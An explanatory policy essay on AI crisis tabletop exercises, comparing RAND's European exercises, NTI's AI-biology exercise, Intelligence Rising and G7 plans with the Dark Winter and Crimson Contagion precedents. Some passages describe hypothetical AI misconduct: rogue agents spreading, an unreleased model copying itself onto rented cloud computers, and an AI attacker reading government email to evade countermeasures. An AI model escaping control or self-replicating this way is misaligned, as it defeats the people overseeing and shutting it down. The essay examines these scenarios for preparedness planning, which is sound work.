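RAND Europe ran exercises in the Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country's exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers, so the findings come from the kind of people who would advise on a real crisis.

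In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can at least put pressure on the model's developer, which it has publicly backed and funded. The second turn introduces an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints. The rival is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and pressure on one developer no longer solves the problem.

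The American players had argued about who was attacking them, while the European players argued about whether they were in a crisis. Nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national emergency. The Europeans also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

The government also had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT and depended on risk assessments from its developer, which had an interest in playing the danger down. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. The designers wrote that conflict of interest into the scenario, but they did not script the time officials lost debating what counted as a crisis.

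The officials wanted agreed thresholds and independent technical experts. They also thought governments could use public funding and contracts to press developers for more information. When issuing warnings, they preferred to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical advice rather than raise a general alarm or stay silent. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and it was unclear whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

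In Robot Insurgency, the government had also depended on AI companies for expertise. This finding is more convincing than it would be from one exercise alone because the two had different stories and players, although both used RAND's format.

### Two other designs

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, NTI held an exercise on AI and biology for 14 senior figures, mostly from universities, companies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, one of the donors to RAND's series, paid for it. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, an unusual outbreak appears in a fictional country. Four weeks later, investigators identify an extremist group that used AI tools to engineer the virus. The third stage is set a year after that, when more than 60 million people have died, and the players become an international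 commission of inquiry.

By that point it is too late to manage the emergency, so the commission has to recommend how to prevent the next one. The players rated several policies by effectiveness, feasibility and burden on legitimate science. They rated managed access highest, a policy that would require researchers to show a legitimate reason for using the most powerful biological design tools. Players were less confident about tools that screen their own output for dangerous designs, and one said that existing screening methods "aren't very good".

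No player wanted to wait and see, and the group broadly agreed that developers should take the lead in setting standards. Several pointed to voluntary screening by companies that make DNA to order as a model. Two of the 14 players worked for one such company, Twist Bioscience, one of them as chief executive. A different group of players might have taken a different view of self-regulation, though that does not make the advice wrong.

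Intelligence Rising is much more like a game. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, compete over several simulated years to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. The controller then works out the results of all the moves together. The other teams react to what a player does, whereas RAND's players face a story the organisers have already written.

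*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams regularly stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Governments tended to react late. Cooperation was difficult and usually required governments to step in. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

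These patterns are suggestive, but the three controllers helped design the game, decided what happened after each move and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed stories in particular directions. They also filled in the written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players came from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, so the games are weaker evidence about how serving officials would behave.

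### Plans and private rehearsals in late 2026

Finance ministries and central banks may be the next to hold exercises. In June 2026, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to look further into the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance. After those officials met in Bangkok in October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said they would hold joint exercises to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), which cites Reuters. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they had not announced a date.

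It is not clear how firm the plan is. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that the ministers have signed off on the exercises. But the French presidency's communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only a discussion of how frontier AI affects cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness".

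The G7 could run an AI crisis exercise using the arrangements it already has for cyberattack exercises. The Bank of Canada (2026) describes an exercise earlier that year that simulated a large cyberattack on every G7 country's financial system. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. They had held a similar exercise in 2024, and this time they tested improvements that came out of earlier simulations and workshops.

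AI companies are also planning for a disaster, but their scenarios concern the public and political revolt that would follow. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water.

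OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi doesn't describe any roles, turns or results, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's sessions resemble a tabletop exercise.

According to Curi, the planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. They think this would be difficult because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. Most of the preparation is educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

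## The case for Dark Winter as a precedent for AI, and its limits

People who argue for AI exercises don't seem to cite Dark Winter. Searches of the web and research papers turn up no AI policy text that names it as a model, though news archives and congressional testimony may contain one. The closest link is Sam Nunn, who played the president in Dark Winter and co-founded NTI, which held the Munich exercise on AI and biology. That was the fifth exercise NTI had run with the conference, according to Severance and colleagues.

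Some advocates cite precedents other than Dark Winter. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes as its model five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice ran in May and June 2024. They explored what would happen if an authoritarian candidate won the US presidency, and the 175 participants included former governors, cabinet members and retired generals. The post calls for similar exercises before capable AI agents arrive, so that decision-makers are prepared. Gellman's exercises pitted presidential orders against lawful efforts to check them, so they are arguably closer than Dark Winter to an AI crisis with an opponent who reacts.

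In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to argue for regular government drills. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests adding AI models to Locked Shields, an existing cyber exercise. One aim of this is to help rival states understand each other's intentions, which was not an aim of Dark Winter. Girven writes that RAND's team learns from its simulations how people think "under conditions that defy ready precedent".

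The case for Dark Winter therefore has to be pieced together from what the exercise did. It would go roughly like this:

1. Leaders have never faced this kind of crisis.
2. Playing it out shows them which powers, plans and supplies are missing.
3. Senior players carry the lesson into government, where other officials believe them.
4. The government prepares.

### Leaders have never faced the crisis

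This is true of AI, probably more so than it was of smallpox. Dark Winter's designers could base their scenario on facts. Smallpox had a long recorded history and a vaccine that worked if given in time, and the United States had a known number of doses. When critics thought the transmission rate was too high, they could point to real outbreaks. Nobody can similarly check how fast the rogue agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario would spread.

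*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) tries to define this difference. In ordinary risk analysis, people can list what might go wrong, even if they can't say how likely each event is, but with frontier AI they can't complete the list. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Writing a scenario moves an event from the third group to the second.

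In the model, each type of catastrophe adds its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss to the expected annual cost. In a hypothetical example, a disaster that strikes once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion adds $2 billion a year. If it has never happened before, an analyst who looks only at past events will leave out that entire $2 billion.

Carpenter, Ezell and their co-authors want some people to write the scenarios and others to estimate their likelihood and cost, so that someone has the job of questioning the story, a job nobody had in Dark Winter.

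In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) take US terrorism insurance as their model. They explain that the Treasury publishes a fictional attack scenario each year and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what the attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter et al. argue that existing AI war games produce no systematic estimates of losses.

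The essay also expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI. This is less convincing, because the Treasury mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. An AI version would also need to ask about likelihood, which is the harder question. It would have to cover disasters that set off other disasters, which the essay concedes could exceed anything in the terrorism scenarios.

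### Missing powers, plans and supplies

Dark Winter's players ran out of vaccine, a shortage that a government could fix by ordering more. An AI crisis may have no equivalent fix. Companies control many of the means of response, and governments can lose what leverage they have over them. This happened in Shamir and colleagues' European exercises once a freely downloadable rival model appeared. Wasil and co-authors warn that the theft of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could have a similar effect.

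The AI may also be the attacker. Unlike a virus, an AI agent might read the government's email and change its plans in response to countermeasures. This would make some of the most natural responses in Dark Winter, such as sharing information quickly between agencies, risky in themselves.

Dark Winter's players knew from the start which disease they faced, but in an AI crisis it could be difficult even to establish that there is a crisis. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 2025 simulation involving China and AGI in which players struggled to verify intelligence and work out a proportionate response.

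Supporters of exercises can fairly reply that an exercise doesn't have to predict the crisis correctly to reveal that nobody knows who is in charge. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown, and the answers don't depend on how likely the scenario is.

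Wasil and colleagues use scenarios in the same way. In one, employees at an AI company are alarmed by a new system but don't know whom in government to contact. That would be a problem in many kinds of emergency. The paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI threats, and regular government interviews of employees at the leading developers. Dark Winter's dispute over the Texas National Guard also supports the reply, since it would have made just as much sense if the exercise had assumed a lower transmission rate.

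The reply is weaker for decisions about what to buy or which technical plan to write. Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet Mengesha and co-authors note that British preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Officials could likewise leave an AI exercise knowing who is in charge but with the wrong plan.

### What senior players learn and pass on

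Dark Winter succeeded in reaching policymakers. Its players testified to Congress, and its organisers briefed the vice president. But such a persuasive exercise can also lead people to repeat its weakest numbers, as happened with the projected million deaths.

Most players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, who are less likely than a former senator to get a hearing in Congress. The European exercises included senior officials, so they are a better test of whether the lesson reaches government, but they took place too recently to show much.

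There is little hard evidence of what people learn from these exercises. *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post introducing an AI-run crisis game, asserts that players consistently gain sharper teamwork, clearer roles and more confidence. It offers no measurements, and more confidence could equally be a bad sign. Organisers' write-ups don't settle what players learn. Health agencies must often produce after-action reports, but a National Academies document notes that they have no standard way of doing so and that worries about liability hinder insightful reports.

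The people who report the results also tend to have a stake in them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the controllers of Intelligence Rising, who admit that they may have steered some of its stories, received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, although about half the games were unpaid. In 2024 the game passed to a British charity set up to manage it. A fixed fee is no reason to favour one ending over another, but people who run games for a living, or to raise awareness of a danger, have reason to think the games are useful, as did Dark Winter's designers, who worked on biodefence.

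The choice of scenarios can bias what officials learn from exercises. According to Mengesha and co-authors, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA involved terrorism. This skewed the resulting list of things the government should be able to do. If most AI exercises are about cyberattacks, officials will probably conclude that they need better cyberdefences. They may be right, but the exercises won't be evidence that other dangers matter less.

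### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

The claim that exercises lead to preparation is the weakest part of the argument. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a new strain of bird flu. The main exercise, from 13 to 16 August, was much bigger than Dark Winter, involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. Agencies practised sharing information and requesting supplies instead of only discussing how they would do so. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

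HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the federal response to a pandemic but had no way to give tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately, and FEMA's disaster fund would probably not be available. American factories could not make enough masks, vaccines, needles or other supplies, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. HHS and FEMA used different information systems, which made it hard to build a shared picture of the national situation. Both also sent briefings to the White House, so nobody was sure which was official.

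Several of these problems came back within months:

- **Supplies.** In September 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) attributes them to high global demand and the fact that the United States made very few of these goods.
- **Information.** GAO found that poor data collection and analysis had left decision-makers with a partial or late view of the pandemic, as the Associated Press (2022) reported.
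- **Leadership.** GAO also described "persistent deficiencies" in how HHS carried out its lead role in public health emergencies, according to the Sun Journal.

The funding is harder to judge. Congress eventually provided about $4.65 trillion for the response, but HHS had worried about delays in the first purchases, which the total doesn't measure.

The exercise also did not test how quickly agencies would notice a new virus, because it began 47 days into the fictional outbreak. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that the government failed to heed public warnings about COVID-19 in January 2020, including news reports that a 1,000-bed hospital was being built in Wuhan.

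HHS doesn't deserve blame for everything it failed to fix. The exercise ended in August 2019 and the final report is dated January 2020, and nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in those five months. Settling which department could give orders to which should have taken less time, but HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

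The government had also known about much of this for years. GAO first urged HHS and the Department of Homeland Security to hold rigorous joint exercises in 2007. Since then, GAO had made 115 recommendations about HHS's leadership and coordination in health emergencies, and HHS had implemented 33. Even after a pandemic that killed 1.2 million Americans, agencies had dealt with only about half of GAO's 428 COVID-19 recommendations by August 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies have only completed about half of GAO's COVID-19 recommendations* (2024).

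Secrecy probably limited Crimson Contagion's influence. HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know, told them to keep it in a locked container, and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. Dark Winter's organisers had gone to Congress and the press, although publicity alone doesn't explain the vaccine order of 2001.

Crimson Contagion may still have helped the real response, since it gave HHS and FEMA staff practice working closely together. But although the right agencies took part and the exercise identified real weaknesses, many of those weaknesses remained when the pandemic arrived. An AI exercise could also be run well and leave many of the weaknesses it finds unfixed.

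### Planning for many crises at once

Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack, but the biological attack that came a few months later used anthrax, which smallpox vaccine does not protect against. Spare hospital capacity and clear lines of authority would have helped in either case.

Mengesha and co-authors want governments to look for that second kind of preparation. They propose starting with many AI crises and working out which government capabilities help in most of them:

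1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The paper covers four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, planners write a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. That gives eight scenarios per threat.
2. **List capabilities.** Each is an action applied to a target, for example containing a model's deployment.
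3. **Rate every capability in every scenario.** Raters ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.
4. **Pick a decision rule.** A cautious government might want whatever helps in the most scenarios without doing much harm. Another might pay only for protection against the worst cases.

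In a small pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployment. A government that developed only the broadly useful capabilities could therefore be well coordinated but still unable to stop a rogue model.

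The pilot also suggests where Dark Winter is most relevant. Existing institutions could provide some of the response to AI-enabled biological attacks and cyberattacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the whole response could fail if one of them were missing.

These results are very preliminary. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they don't put much weight on the exact ranking. They also chose the scenarios, preferring the more severe one when several fitted. Their method makes planners less dependent on a single scenario, but people still have to come up with the scenarios.

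A table of ratings also cannot replace the participants. It could list "command of the National Guard" as one of the president's capabilities, but it took Nunn, arguing with an angry governor, to show that a president might have that power and decide not to use it.
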